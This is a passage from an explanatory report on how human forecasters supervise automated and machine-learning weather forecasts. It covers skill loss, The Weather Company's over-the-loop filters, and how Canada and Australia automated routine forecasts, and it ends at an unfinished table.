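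The Phoenix team improved on the automated text by more than the organisers had expected and did significantly better than the official forecasts. The office repeated the trial a few months later, got the same result, and then turned it into a training course. More than a dozen other groups took a one-week version, including one made up only of senior staff and another of recent graduates. According to McCarthy and colleagues, every group greatly improved on the automated forecast and beat the official forecasts at least slightly.

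It is surprising that forecasts improved when forecasters had less information. Sills's explanation was that, without models, they had to spend more time on analysis and diagnosis and on making their own prognoses. Patrick McCarthy, a co-founder of the project, similarly concluded in a review of *Minding the Weather*, a book on expert forecasters, that forecasters had become so dependent on models that their performance suffered. The speed of the change again suggests complacency rather than lost skill, because experienced forecasters who had lost the ability to diagnose the weather would not have recovered it within a week or two.

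The official forecasters whom the Phoenix teams beat were producing the public forecast themselves, not supervising an automated one. Phoenix is therefore evidence that relying on models can harm forecasters who make forecasts, but it doesn't directly measure what happens to those who supervise automated ones.

The Phoenix forecasters also had a computer forecast, since they started with the SCRIBE text, which gave them a model's view of the weather. So people did better with one automated forecast and many observations than with a full set of models. That advantage should be greatest for the next several hours, when current observations are most useful for predicting the weather. Purcell and Carlsen later found at the same office that a skilled forecaster could barely improve on SCRIBE for days three to five, even with models to consult.

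The trial also placed forecasters in a special project with detailed scoring, and people often try harder in those circumstances. The office's official forecasts improved considerably after 2001, and Purcell and Carlsen credit both the revival of short-term forecasting techniques and the information from detailed verification. Snellman's offices had improved with weekly scores and no ban on models, so some of the Phoenix gain may have come from the scoring. Models were also much coarser in 2001, so forecasters would lose more by working without them today.

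Even with these reservations, the results are hard to dismiss, because more than a dozen groups with different levels of experience all did better than colleagues who had more guidance. Forecasters' habits, as well as their knowledge, evidently affected their forecasts.

### Forecast managers and airline pilots

Stuart and colleagues reported the Seattle suggestion that meteorologists become "forecast managers", like airline pilots. They included a fallback in which the managers would return to their traditional roles, especially in severe weather, if data or computers failed catastrophically. This assumes that the managers could still perform those roles after months or years of managing.

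On 1 June 2009, the crew of Air France Flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris had to take over when the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic. Ice crystals had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. A pilot pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and the crew did not recover from the stall. All 228 people on board died, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings.

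A US severe-storms forecaster has cited the accident as a warning to the profession and suggested teaching new forecasters about it. The forecaster argues that those who let their diagnostic skills decay will fail as the crew did, probably in a rare and violent event such as a tornado outbreak, for which the automated guidance has few precedents.

The accident raises a fair objection to the idea that people can step back in whenever the automation fails. A forecast office is different, partly because the crew had minutes and forecasters usually have hours. They can call a colleague, consult another model or wait for the next balloon. But forecasters are worse off in another way. The autopilot sounded a warning when it disconnected, so the crew knew at once that they were in control, whereas an automated forecast of 81°F looks the same whether or not the model has represented the fog correctly.

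Pilots also get practice that the forecast manager might not. They commonly take off and land by hand, and airlines test them in simulators. Even so, their skills can fade unevenly. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation switched off. Most could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments well, including those who said they rarely practised. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument.

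This aviation finding is the most worrying one for meteorologists, because diagnosing the weather is nearly all mental work. Forecasters might stay quick with the editing software long after losing the ability to judge when to use it. Casner and colleagues also suggested that pilots keep these mental skills better if they actively follow the flight while the automation flies. A forecaster can do the equivalent by working out what the weather should do next and comparing that with the automated forecast.

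The comparison with pilots therefore supports supervision only if weather services adopt pilots' training as well as their supervisory role. It also suggests that a forecast manager needs a regular part of the job that is always done by hand, similar to take-off and landing for a pilot.

### Ways to stay in practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. That can be impractical in a chemical plant, where a mistake may ruin a batch or cause an accident. It is easier in forecasting, because a practice forecast need not reach the public. A forecaster can analyse the morning's surface map by hand and write down tomorrow's high and the chance of storms before looking at the guidance, while the automated forecast goes out on time. This would restore the feedback on their own judgment that forecasters lose when they only supervise.

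Daily discussion can also help forecasters stay skilled. Snellman quotes a letter from J. S. Sawyer, a British pioneer of numerical forecasting, who regretted that time pressure had ended the daily map discussions in the forecast room. Sawyer doubted that formal training gave younger forecasters the insight his generation had gained from talking over the weather every day. Sills told Canadian Geographic, in *Predicting the storm* (2012), that forecasters who see something happen repeatedly can form a rule of thumb without understanding why it happens. From 2004 Sills ran a summer programme that placed researchers in forecast offices, partly to pass on that understanding.

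Simulations can supply the rare events that ordinary shifts lack. An office can replay an old storm with the observations arriving in their original order and ask the forecaster to decide at each step whether to change the guidance. A forecaster could work through ten busts in a week this way, compared with three a year in the earlier calculation. But trainers must also include days when the guidance was right, or forecasters will learn to distrust it and make needless changes when they return to work. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so trainees need general strategies as well as practice cases.

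Regular scoring takes fewer resources. The Western Region's contest required only two stations for each forecast area and a weekly printout, and it seems to have restored forecasters' interest quickly. But if a contest rewards any improvement over guidance, forecasters may try to win by making the one-degree changes that Brooks considered a waste of time. A service that wants forecasters to supervise could instead score how often they catch large errors and how often they leave good forecasts alone.

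Better alerts would help with complacency and lapses in vigilance. Software can compare each hour's observations with the automated forecast and alert the forecaster when the gap grows. In the coastal town, it might flag at 10 a.m. that the temperature is 64°F when the forecast was 72°F. Some people will have left for the beach by then, so such an alert is a backup for a forecaster who should have noticed the fog earlier.

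People ignore alerts when there are too many. Suppose an office monitors 100 stations every hour and the software raises a false alert in 1 per cent of its checks. The office gets 24 false alerts a day. If one important error occurs each week, forecasters have to pick it out from 168 false alerts. Requiring several neighbouring stations to disagree with the forecast would remove many of these, but would also miss some small storms. An alert shows only that something is wrong. Predicting what will happen next still takes the skill that Snellman and Sills were worried about.

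Practice takes up some of the time that automation is supposed to free. Sills suggested in the *CMOS Bulletin* that forecasters might justifiably spend as much as half of their annual schedule on training and applied research, compared with a nominal 20 per cent in the Canadian service at the time. If forecasters spend 50 per cent of their time on operational shifts instead of 80, an office needs 60 per cent more of them to cover the same shifts. Supervision could reduce the number of shifts, but a service that cuts its staff in full proportion will have nobody to release for practice.

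### Reliance on machine-learning guidance

Machine-learning models may make complacency worse because they are accurate and their errors are unfamiliar. A forecaster who has used a physical model for ten years knows that it handles fog badly, but hasn't had time to learn the weaknesses of a model introduced last year. Stuart and colleagues warned in 2022 that a machine-learning system can produce unrealistic output for extreme events that are rare in its training data. They wrote that forecasters need to remain expert in mesoanalysis, the close study of weather features from a few kilometres to a few hundred kilometres across, to recognise such output.

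A forecast that looks real can also discourage forecasters from checking it. High-resolution physical models now produce simulated radar pictures that closely resemble real ones, and Stuart and colleagues cautioned that this realism can "lull" a forecaster into accepting the picture as fact. They thought showing the results of many model runs together would partly help, because a range of different storms is harder to mistake for an observation.

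Canada, where Phoenix began, now faces this question in daily operations. In May 2026 Environment and Climate Change Canada (2026) announced that it had begun using a hybrid system that combines machine learning with its conventional model. Its scientists and meteorologists had run the hybrid beside the older model for about a year and tested it on past storms. *Canada to launch hybrid AI weather model to strengthen forecasting* (2026) had described meteorologists' judgement as "critical" to interpreting the results. The department's *Artificial intelligence integration roadmap for numerical weather and environmental predictions* calls for early staff training. These intentions are sensible, but they don't show how forecasters use the new guidance, and the older evidence from Phoenix and the cockpit experiments can't show this either.

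Relying heavily on guidance might have improved the official hurricane tracks in 2025. But it becomes a problem when forecasters rely on guidance just as heavily on days when they have good reason to doubt it.

A service could measure this by asking forecasters to record a forecast before they see the guidance and again afterwards. Psychologists who study advice use a simple ratio for such cases:

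reliance = (final forecast − first forecast) / (guidance − first forecast).

Suppose a forecaster expects 73°F on the foggy coast, sees guidance of 81°F and settles on 79°F. The ratio is (79 − 73) / (81 − 73), or 0.75, so the forecaster has moved three-quarters of the way to the guidance. That may be right on ordinary days, when the guidance is usually better than the forecaster's first guess. But if the ratio is also 0.75 on days of sea fog, which the model is known to handle badly, the forecaster is giving up most of a correction that the public needed. Repeating the exercise every year would also show whether forecasters' first guesses, made before seeing the guidance, are getting worse, which is the skill loss that Snellman feared.

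## How does a forecaster work with an over-the-loop system?

Since July 2014, forecasters at The Weather Company have supervised an automated forecast instead of editing one. *Overview of The Weather Company's Principal Forecasting Methodologies* (Neilley, Rose and colleagues, 2015) lists Google, Apple, Yahoo and most North American television stations among the company's outlets. The company described the system in a patent application, wrote an account of a fictional forecaster's day, and surveyed its staff after a year. These sources describe the job in unusual detail.

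Under the old system, forecasters edited the guidance in a program called Digit and then released it. They couldn't release finished parts early, because the temperature at noon has to be consistent with the temperature at one o'clock and in the next town. In their patent application, *Generating Weather Forecasts with Human Over-the-Loop Oversight*, Rose and Tupaj (2016) put the total wait at two to three hours for a large area with fine detail. By then some regional models ran every hour, so a forecast could be two model runs out of date when it appeared. They add that forecasters working this way sometimes refuse new guidance, as the US grid editors did, because starting again would mean more work.

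The forecast the company wanted to publish was also far too big to edit. It covers the world on a 4 km grid, hour by hour, for 384 hours (16 days), with 15-minute steps in the first six hours. The grid has more than 35 million points, according to Koval, Williams and colleagues (2016) in *Recent Advances in The Weather Company's 1 - 15 Day Forecasting Guidance Infrastructure*, so one weather element has over 13 billion values. The square inland US office in the earlier example had about 730,000 values for all its elements together.

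The company considered removing forecasters altogether. Its meteorologists persuaded management not to, and Rose and colleagues call full automation "a bridge too far". They believed that forecasters still improved the first 60 hours or so, especially for precipitation and for unusual or high-impact weather, and would continue to for another 10 to 20 years. They gave no scores to support this. As a compromise, the company kept the forecasters but gave them no time to check and adjust the guidance before it went out.

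### Rules for forecasts that don't exist yet

A forecaster in this system draws a polygon on a map, gives it a start and end time, and attaches a filter, a qualifier or a blurb. A filter changes the forecast numbers inside the polygon. A qualifier adds a stock phrase, such as "scattered frost", without changing the numbers. A blurb is a message in the forecaster's own words, for example about when a tropical storm will arrive and how high the sea may rise.

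The software stores these polygons in a separate database and never writes them into the guidance. When somebody opens a weather app, the server takes the newest guidance for the requested location, finds the polygons that cover it, applies their filters and adds any text. It repeats this for every request. *Forecast applications driven by High-Performance Computing at The Weather Company* (Hutchinson, 2016) reported an average of 11 billion forecasts a day, each created in about 11 milliseconds.

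A filter saved at 9 a.m. will also act on guidance that arrives at noon, so the forecaster is writing a rule for numbers that nobody has seen yet. The wording of the rule matters a good deal. Rose and Tupaj describe one kind of filter that adds or subtracts a fixed amount and another, called a clip, that keeps values within limits. In the coastal town with the fog bank, where the guidance gives 81°F and the forecaster expects 73, either kind would do at first. They part company when new model runs arrive:

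| Newest guidance | Filter that subtracts 8°F | Filter that allows nothing above 73°F |
|---|---|---|
| 81°F | 73°F | 73°F |
| 76°F | 68°F | 73°F |
| 71°F | 63°F | 71°F |

If the later runs begin to represent the fog, the first filter keeps correcting an error that has mostly gone. The second filter changes the forecast less and less, and by the last row it makes no change. But if the fog clears early and new guidance correctly gives 80°F, the town's forecast stays at 73°F until the second filter expires or somebody removes it.

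A third kind of filter rescales values from one range to another. In Rose and Tupaj's example, a forecaster wants rain chances between 0 and 80 per cent to lie between 25 and 54 per cent instead. A chance of 60 per cent is three-quarters of the way up the old range, so the software puts it three-quarters of the way up the new one:

25 + 0.75 × (54 − 25) = 46.75 per cent.

This pulls in the extremes but keeps the wetter places wetter than the drier ones.

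When filters overlap, the software applies each one to the result of the last. Suppose the guidance is 33°F, one filter subtracts 2 degrees and another allows nothing below 32°F. The result is 32°F if the subtraction comes first and 31°F if it comes second. Priority codes set the order, and some codes make one filter cancel another. In one of Rose and Tupaj's examples, five filters cover the same point, and the software ignores the one that removes precipitation because its code lets any other filter cancel it. A forecaster who forgot that rule could leave rain in the forecast where they meant to remove it.

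Every filter has an end time, but the forecaster can make it recur on later days or every day from then on. A filter that recurs indefinitely amounts to post-processing that a forecaster has added by hand.

Senior forecasters can also change how much weight each model gets in the blend. They do this in a separate program, and the change goes through automatic checks before the next run uses it. A filter affects one area for a few hours, but new weights can alter the guidance across a whole region, and the forecaster can't see the combined result beforehand. Rose and colleagues did not expect anyone to use the weights for quick corrections.

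### Snow beside Lake Superior

Rose and colleagues illustrate the job with an invented forecaster called Marco, who starts a ten-hour shift in Atlanta at 8 a.m. on 29 October 2014. Two other forecasters are on duty. Marco will spend about six hours with the over-the-loop software and the rest on television briefings, reports and talks with the company's specialists.

An early winter storm is heading for north-eastern Minnesota and upper Michigan. Marco expects snow, but thinks little of it will settle near Lake Superior during the day, because the lake is still fairly warm. He draws a polygon from the northern edge of Duluth across the lake to Michigan and chooses a ready-made filter called "No Accumulation". Tracing the shoreline would take a while, so he limits the filter to points below 800 feet. The lake's surface is at about 600 feet, so the only land the filter affects is a low strip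 along the shore. He wants the forecast to show snow settling overnight, so he sets the filter to expire at 00 UTC, or 7 p.m. in Duluth. The public forecast doesn't change until he submits his session to the server.

The filter cuts the snow ratio, which is the depth of snow produced per inch of water, to almost zero. At a ratio of 10, 0.3 inches of water falling as snow makes 3 inches of snow. The filter doesn't change the temperature, the type of precipitation or the amount of water, so a user by the harbour still sees snow in the forecast but hardly any accumulation. The table applies the filter to four invented places, each with 0.3 inches of water forecast.

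| Place and time | Inside the polygon? | Before 7 p.m.? | Below 800 feet? | Snow depth in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour at 620 feet, 3 p.m. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost none |
| Hill suburb at 1,300 feet, 3 p.m. | Yes | Yes | No | 3 inches |
| Harbour at 620 feet, 10 p.m. | Yes | No | Yes | 3 inches |
| Town outside the polygon at 700 feet, 3 p.m. | No | Yes | Yes | 3 inches |

Other filters can have a fourth test, which depends on the weather in the guidance. For instance, a filter that keeps ice out of the forecast acts only where the forecast temperature and the chances of rain, snow and ice would together produce it.

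Marco adds more rules for the same storm. He suspects the guidance will forecast overnight temperatures that are too low under thick cloud, so one filter raises the temperature to 32°F wherever the guidance gives less than about 32°F and at least 75 per cent cloud cover. Another filter keeps overnight snowfall between 2 and 4 inches in a band further from the lake.

Later that morning he turns to a cluster of thunderstorms in Arkansas. The automated six-hour forecast moves it north-east, but he expects it to go east and south. He adds one filter to raise the chance of rain along the path he expects and another to show any storms there as strong. Both expire after a few hours, in case nobody has time to come back to them. He also emails his colleagues about the error, because the software tends to make it with storm clusters of this type. The email won't improve that day's forecast, but it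 may lead to a permanent correction.

Before leaving, Marco looks at 30 to 40 published forecasts to see whether his changes have worked. The system has about 2,500 checkpoints in the contiguous United States, so he has looked at less than 2 per cent of them. By now he thinks the snowfall forecast for the western lakes is probably too high, but his shift is over and he leaves it for the evening team.

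The company wrote this story to show how it wanted forecasters to work, so everything in it goes smoothly. Still, it shows a more active kind of supervision than the common picture of a person waiting for an alarm. Marco spends most of a shift deciding what the guidance will get wrong, and he adds advice that can't be expressed as numbers in the grid. CASTAC's *Deep Thunder*, an essay on an anthropology blog, describes the human's task as preventing "glaring gaffes", which is only part of what Marco does.

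### What the forecasters thought after a year

In June 2015 the company asked its Atlanta forecasters about the new system. Most questions got only a few answers. The comments, which Rose and colleagues printed without names or counts, show what forecasters liked and disliked but not how many agreed.

Most forecasters said the system worked well, and the benefit they mentioned most was saving time. One forecaster used to need up to two hours to finish the first 60 hours of the forecast for a third of the country, but now felt confident in it after about 30 minutes. Snow forecasts in particular had become much quicker to make. Another forecaster liked no longer having to decide when to load new model data, because the system loaded it continuously. Forecasters also found it easier to adjust the forecast in the western mountains, where elevation changes sharply over short distances.

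Giving up control was hard at first. Managers encouraged forecasters to change only "dumb" forecasts and leave the rest alone. One forecaster admitted it had been difficult to believe "that I was not improving the forecast as much as I thought". This is one person's impression, but forecasters in Australia's Northern Territory learned much the same from their scores. Some forecasters felt comfortable within days or weeks, while others needed several months or were still finding odd results a year later. They had practised for six months before the launch, but one said the real work was different from what they had expected.

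The most serious complaint was that forecasters couldn't easily see the forecast they were supervising. New guidance reached the public at once, but the maps that showed it to forecasters lagged by 20 to 30 minutes, and one respondent put the wait at more than an hour. Cloud cover and hourly temperature had no maps. To find an error sooner, a forecaster had to click on places one by one and read the forecast for each, which several people called "hunt and peck" and one compared to looking for a needle in a haystack.

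This is a flaw in the tools, but it weakens the central argument for supervision. The company had removed the delay before publication, but forecasters now had to wait to check what it had published. For half an hour, users could be reading a bad forecast that nobody in the office had seen on a map. The old system was also slow, but forecasters knew what was going out.

Forecasters also disliked how often the forecast changed. A detailed model may produce a realistic-looking line of thunderstorms but place it 50 miles off, and the next run may place it somewhere else. The chance of rain in one town could then go from 80 per cent to 20 and back to 60. In winter, a predicted high could move back and forth across freezing, and customers asked why. Forecasters could steady the numbers with filters, but some found that the filters accumulated until the screen became hard to use.

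The third complaint was about how the maps looked. A filter changes the forecast only inside its polygon, so it can leave a ragged edge on a map. During development, managers had assured forecasters that this wouldn't matter, because far more customers used forecasts for single places than used maps. By 2015, according to one respondent, managers were discouraging or even forbidding some corrections because they spoiled the graphics. The respondent thought those corrections usually made the forecast much better. Nobody published scores to check that, but corrections now plainly had to keep the map tidy as well as fix a wrong forecast.

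A few respondents doubted the guidance itself. They thought it performed poorly for snow showers downwind of the Great Lakes and for the Santa Ana winds of southern California, both of which depend on local geography. One had heard that it predicted winds of only 10 to 20 mph at Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, as Tropical Storm Ana came ashore in May 2015. Another feared that letting the models determine most of the forecast would lead to Snellman's "meteorological cancer".

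### Did supervision make the forecasts better?

Temperature and precipitation forecasts became more accurate in the first year, but Rose and colleagues credited much of the improvement to the new underlying automated system. The company had changed its guidance, publishing speed and forecasters' role at about the same time, and the weather also differs from year to year, so the scores can't show how much each contributed.

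It is not even clear how much better the guidance was. Koval and colleagues describe the new version as mainly a technological advance, with a finer grid and hourly steps, that kept much of the older method. One forecaster in the survey thought it was clearly superior. Another complained that, unlike the old system, it didn't correct itself after a run of forecasts that were too warm, and that it was now too warm in the Southeast and Mid-Atlantic. By January 2016 the company was already installing a replacement, which made before-and-after comparisons even harder.

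Because the software keeps the forecasters' filters separate from the guidance, the company could measure the filters' added value by producing two forecasts for the same place and minute, one with the filters and one without. A service whose forecasters overwrite the grid would have to save a separate copy of the guidance to do the same. The test would miss the effect of changes to the model weights, since those alter the guidance, but it would still answer the main question. Rose and colleagues reported no such comparison.

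### The system since 2015

Hutchinson's slides from October 2016 show forecasters over the loop for consumer forecasts but both "over and in the loop" for those the company sells to businesses. For turbulence warnings to airlines, for example, software calculated where the air would be rough, then forecasters updated the result and condensed it into areas on a map. People can prepare these warnings by hand because an airline dispatcher needs only a small number of clear ones, but they couldn't do the same for 11 billion consumer forecasts a day.

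By January 2020 forecasters were also using the same polygon software to manage guidance on hazards along flight routes, erase radar echoes that were not rain or snow, and publish forecasts for the coming weeks and seasons (Lidrbauch, 2020, *Humans over the Forecast Loop at The Weather Company, an IBM Business*). The consumer forecast by then covered more than 2 billion locations, and new model data arrived at least every hour. Lidrbauch considered it impractical to let a person hold up publication at that scale.

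The company still works this way and now advertises it. In *The human intelligence behind the forecast*, an undated page on its website, The Weather Company calls the approach "proprietary", although aviation planners were using the term "over-the-loop" in 2007. The company employs more than 100 meteorologists and promises in *Enterprise Weather Forecast Services* that an expert is "regularly auditing AI output in real-time". In 2025 it reported producing 25 billion forecasts a day, which would leave each of 100 meteorologists with 250 million to audit. The promise makes sense only if auditing means watching regions and weather systems and writing rules for them, as Marco did.

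In a press release, The Weather Company (2025) also claimed that it was nearly four times as likely as its closest rival to be the most accurate forecaster, and listed human supervision among four reasons. The company had commissioned the study behind this figure from ForecastWatch, a firm that scores weather forecasts. ForecastWatch counted how often each of 24 providers came first on 84 measures from 2021 to 2024.

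Counting first places doesn't measure the size of the lead. If one provider beats another by 0.1°F on eight measures and loses by 1°F on two, it comes first four times as often but has a larger average error. ForecastWatch's other results are closer. Its *Analysis of 2024 One-to-Five Day Out Forecasts* ranked Microsoft first worldwide, with 79.51 per cent accuracy, and The Weather Channel, The Weather Company's consumer brand, second, with 79.23. When ForecastWatch (2026) announced its first annual awards in August, Microsoft won the consumer prize for days one to seven in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. The Weather Company was not among the winners listed, but only providers with 12 continuous months of data could enter, and ForecastWatch did not name the losers in the announcement.

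None of these rankings separates the forecasters' work from the software's, but the company's 14-day results suggest that the software accounts for much of its lead. According to the press release, the company was nearly six times as likely as its closest rival to come first for 14-day forecasts. Its forecasters made most of their changes to the first 48 hours of a forecast, at least in 2015, so they can't have had much effect on results two weeks ahead.

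The blend that forecasters supervise now includes machine-learning models. On its website, The Weather Company acknowledges that these models may produce weather elements that are physically inconsistent with each other, and that they predict rare events poorly. It gives the poor prediction of rare events as a reason to keep forecasters. In another article, the company claims that software and forecasters do better together than either does alone, which is plausible, but it offers no measurements.

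The forecast is also about to become more detailed. MITRE (2026), a non-profit research organisation, announced in April that the company would use its high-resolution weather data to develop an AI forecasting system with a 1 km grid. The Atlanta forecasters already found it hopeless to check the forecast one place at a time in 2015, and this would be even less practical on a 1 km grid, which has 16 times as many points as a 4 km grid.

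## How did Canada and Australia automate routine forecasts?

The national weather services of Canada and Australia automated their routine forecasts in stages, unlike The Weather Company, which changed its whole operation at once. In 2003 the Meteorological Service of Canada told its forecasters to concentrate on high-impact weather and planned to automate the rest. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology decided what to leave to software by scoring its forecasters against an automated forecast for years, then dropping many of the manual edits that didn't help.

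### Five centres for a very large country

David Sills recounts in the Canadian Meteorological and Oceanographic Society's *CMOS Bulletin* that senior managers in Canada, under financial pressure, proposed to cut costs by centralising forecasting and relying more on NWP. They reduced the regional centres for public and marine forecasts from 14 to five, renamed these Storm Prediction Centres, and moved aviation forecasting to two centres in Edmonton and Montreal. They also promised forecasters better tools and more science in their daily routine.

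Canada's weather service had a lot of routine work to automate. It issued 1.5 million weather forecasts and 15,000 severe-weather warnings a year, or about 4,100 forecasts and 41 warnings a day, according to *Progress and Future Directions of the Canadian Weather and Environmental Prediction Systems* by Michel Jean, who ran the service's weather operations (Jean, 2011).

Sills pointed out a problem with the plan. Each new centre covered more than 1,000,000 square kilometres, and the weather is rarely quiet across an area that large. Merging 14 areas into five gave each centre an average of nearly three old areas. If three old areas each had routine weather on 80 per cent of days, independently of one another, all three would have it together on only 51 per cent of days (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Neighbouring areas tend to have similar weather, so the real drop would be smaller, but centralising still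 reduces the number of quiet days at each centre. Each centre also had fewer forecasters than had previously worked in its region.

The plan can still work, because forecasters can leave the quiet parts of their area to software while they work on a storm elsewhere. But somebody has to decide which parts are quiet, and a local storm is easier to overlook in a larger area. Sills lists how to tell routine from high-impact weather each day among the questions the restructuring left open.

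### What Canadian forecasters wanted

The Meteorological Service of Canada held three-day Forecasters Forums on these questions in Victoria in 2003, Toronto in 2004 and Montreal in 2005. According to the service's annual report for 2002–03, more than 150 people attended the first, including 100 operational meteorologists, and it was the first event of its kind in 130 years of Canadian forecasting. Over 60 per cent of the service's operational forecasters attended at least one forum, so the views expressed came from more than a few enthusiasts. Sills reports what "most" participants thought but gives no vote counts.

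Most forecasters accepted that software would produce the routine forecasts. They also wanted forecasters to be the "heart of weather prediction", directing the process and using models as guidance. They thought forecasters could predict dangerous weather well only if they analysed and diagnosed the weather by hand every day, which would help them spot trouble early and avoid the skill loss described above.

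Those two positions are compatible, since a forecaster can study the weather closely without typing the forecast for every town. But the daily analysis takes up some of the time that automation saves, and the service had already reduced the number of forecasters in expectation of that saving.

Participants also compared three designs for forecasting software. All three stored the forecast as numbers in a database but differed in what the forecaster changed. The table uses the example of a forecaster who expects a cold front to arrive three hours later than the model predicts.

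| Design | Example | What the forecaster edits | How to delay the front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point matrix | SCRIBE, which the Canadian service used | A table of weather elements for each chosen place | Change the times in the table for each place |
| Grid | IFPS, the US system | A map of each element at each time | Change the temperature, wind and rain maps for the hours affected |
| Weather objects | Forecast Production Assistant (FPA) | Lines, areas and fields that represent features such as fronts and rain | Move the front and its rain area, then adjust the temperature and wind to match |

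Most participants found maps more intuitive than tables of points, and better suited to large areas and local effects. Most also preferred editing objects, such as fronts, to editing plain grids, because moving a front is closer to how a meteorologist thinks. This resembles the complaint from Anchorage that editing surface grids one by one breaks the link between them. Even with objects, though, the forecaster still has the extra work of making the fields agree with the front.

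### Sills's proposal

Sills used the forums' results to propose a role for forecasters. They would first use observations to work out what the atmosphere is doing now, before choosing a model run or ensemble as the basis for the forecast. They would load it into a database of weather objects shared by all the offices. They would then use the model, the previous shift's forecast and their own understanding to build a series of maps showing how fronts, cloud and rain should move.

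On a routine day, forecasters might make only small adjustments to the previous shift's maps. If they saw signs of dangerous weather, they would focus mostly on its timing, place and strength, and revise the maps as new observations arrived. Software would turn the database into forecasts. The Canadian service already had a separate group of meteorologists who would explain the forecast to users, and Sills wanted them to work shifts beside the forecasters.

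Under Sills's proposal, even quiet-weather forecasts come by default from the forecaster and the previous shift, and the software only writes up what they have drawn. American forecasters were already carrying their old grids forward in much the same way, which had made them slow to accept new guidance. The proposal would have spared forecasters some of the drudgery of grid editing, but it called for more human involvement in routine forecasts than the 2003 plan did.

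By 2009 the service had completed the restructuring and acted on some of the forums' recommendations, but it had not committed itself to object-based forecasting. Several commercial and government offices were using the FPA, which the service had developed. In 2011 Jean listed a new SCRIBE system for short-range forecasts among that year's additions. Jean planned to build the next forecasting system around NinJo, a workstation that Canada was developing with Germany, Switzerland and Denmark, and described it as a tool for "effective forecaster intervention". In Jean's talk, the forecaster's duties included severe-weather forecasting, advice, quality checks and "supervision of forecast systems". These duties are closer to working over the loop than to the role Sills proposed.

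In 2008 Canada's weather service called itself "one of the most automated weather services in the world", according to an evaluation by its parent department, Environment Canada. A federal audit that year also called Canada a world leader in automating regular forecasts. The people interviewed for the evaluation reported growing success in identifying severe weather, but also concerns about how promptly warnings reached the public. One interviewee said that in two emergencies the forecasts were good, but decision makers did not fully understand them and took too little preventive action. These interviews can't show whether forecasters predicted storms better because they had stopped writing routine forecasts.

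### The first cut in New South Wales

Australia automated its routine forecasts using the American grid editor, the GFE. The Bureau of Meteorology began using it in 2008 and planned to install it in all seven regional forecast centres within two years. Just and Foley report that this took another six years and extra government money. American offices had written their own mismatched tools, so the Bureau gave every centre the same tools and only a few kinds of guidance to start from.

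Managers in the New South Wales office worried about the workload of editing seven days of grids. They promoted a standard procedure for the later days so that forecasters could concentrate on the first few days and on high-impact weather. In 2012 local meteorologists turned the procedure into a program called FirstCutForecast.

The program takes most of its numbers from the Gridded Operational Consensus Forecast, a blend of models with their recurring errors removed. It then applies known improvements, such as stronger winds around high mountains, runs the GFE's tools to fill in weather types such as "isolated showers" or "patchy frost", and keeps the forecast elements consistent with one another. New South Wales forecasters used it to forecast days five to seven and changed the result only if they had a strong reason based on the effect on the community.

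Other offices seldom used the program. Their managers did not press forecasters to use it, and the early versions could not forecast thunderstorms, drizzle, fog or frost and labelled all rain as "showers". Forecasters also disliked blends of models because they smear out a front or a rain band when the models disagree about its position. Many preferred to show one detailed and physically sensible sequence of weather.

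That preference can lower a forecast's score even when the forecaster understands the weather well. Foley, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) noted in *Grid-Based Forecasting and the Role of the Weather Forecaster* that a single story about the large-scale weather may not give the best forecast for each 6 km grid square. If a forecaster thinks a rain band has a 60 per cent chance of crossing a town, drawing the band over the town gives a clear story, but a 60 per cent chance of rain is the better forecast for residents.

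### A framework for deciding what to automate

From 2015, Bureau researchers tested whether these edits were worth making. Griffiths, Jack and colleagues set out a method, which they applied first to rain, in *Advice for Automation of Forecasts* (listed under April 2017 in the Bureau of Meteorology's *Bureau Research Report (BRR) series index list*, 2026). Just and Foley describe how the Bureau then extended it to other weather elements, using FirstCutForecast as the benchmark that forecasters had to beat.

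Jack, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) asked in *Verification of probabilistic rainfall forecasts* whether the automated rain forecast was good enough to publish. They agreed with forecasters on which qualities to score, then compared the official and automated forecasts. They broke the results down by place and time, which revealed faults that a national average could have hidden. Neither forecast was better everywhere. Forecasters predicted too little rain over inland areas in winter, while the software predicted too much in the tropics and along the coast.

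After the comparison began, some offices' rain forecasts suddenly improved relative to the automated ones, possibly because forecasters had begun to see their scores. Tests used to decide whether to automate may therefore underestimate what forecasters can do if those tested have never had feedback. Snellman's 1975 contest in the American West also suggested this.

A system called Jive now makes these comparisons. Loveday and colleagues describe two sets of dashboards. One compares competing forecasts over several months, for people deciding what to automate. The other shows forecasters how the official forecast, the automated one and the models did over the past few days, so they can look for repeated errors. The automated forecast is AutoFcst, a full set of grids that the GFE produces without human editing.

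Jive scores forecasts against weather stations instead of a gridded analysis because forecasters said they would trust the results more. The gridded rainfall analysis, for example, ran to 9 a.m. local time, which did not match the forecast periods. The team left out stations that poorly represent their grid square, such as one on the edge of an exposed cliff. Stations are sparse in some areas, but scoring against them avoids the bias that favoured the Blend in the 2016 American comparison.

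### When two forecasts answer different questions

Some apparent differences in skill between the software and forecasters arose because they were predicting different things. For years the Bureau had not specified what its hourly wind forecast meant. The software predicted a middle value for the wind at each hour, while forecasters tended to predict the strongest sustained wind during the hour because that was more useful for warnings.

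Suppose the wind is 30 km/h at 3 p.m. but reaches 36 km/h at 3.20. The correct forecast is 30 by the first definition and 36 by the second. Whichever definition the Bureau chose for scoring, a forecast that was perfect by the other would be scored as 6 km/h off.

The Bureau solved this by publishing two wind grids, one for the wind on the hour and one for the peak ten-minute average within half an hour of it. The two are closely related, so researchers fitted a straight line to past observations and used it to calculate the peak from the on-the-hour value. In a test on spring 2019, the calculated peaks were more accurate than both the forecasters' winds and the old automated ones on all seven days of the forecast.

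Foley, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) call such conflicts "service tensions" in *Using Evidence to Streamline Forecast Production*. One number in the database has to serve several purposes, which forecasters had been quietly balancing. Before software can take over, the weather service must decide what the number means or create a second one.

### Which edits survived

The table lists Jive's results for the Australian edits described earlier and for one other edit, to the chance of rain. Gains are in days of lead time where possible.

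| Human edit | Where and when scored | Result | What the Bureau did |
|---|---|---|---|
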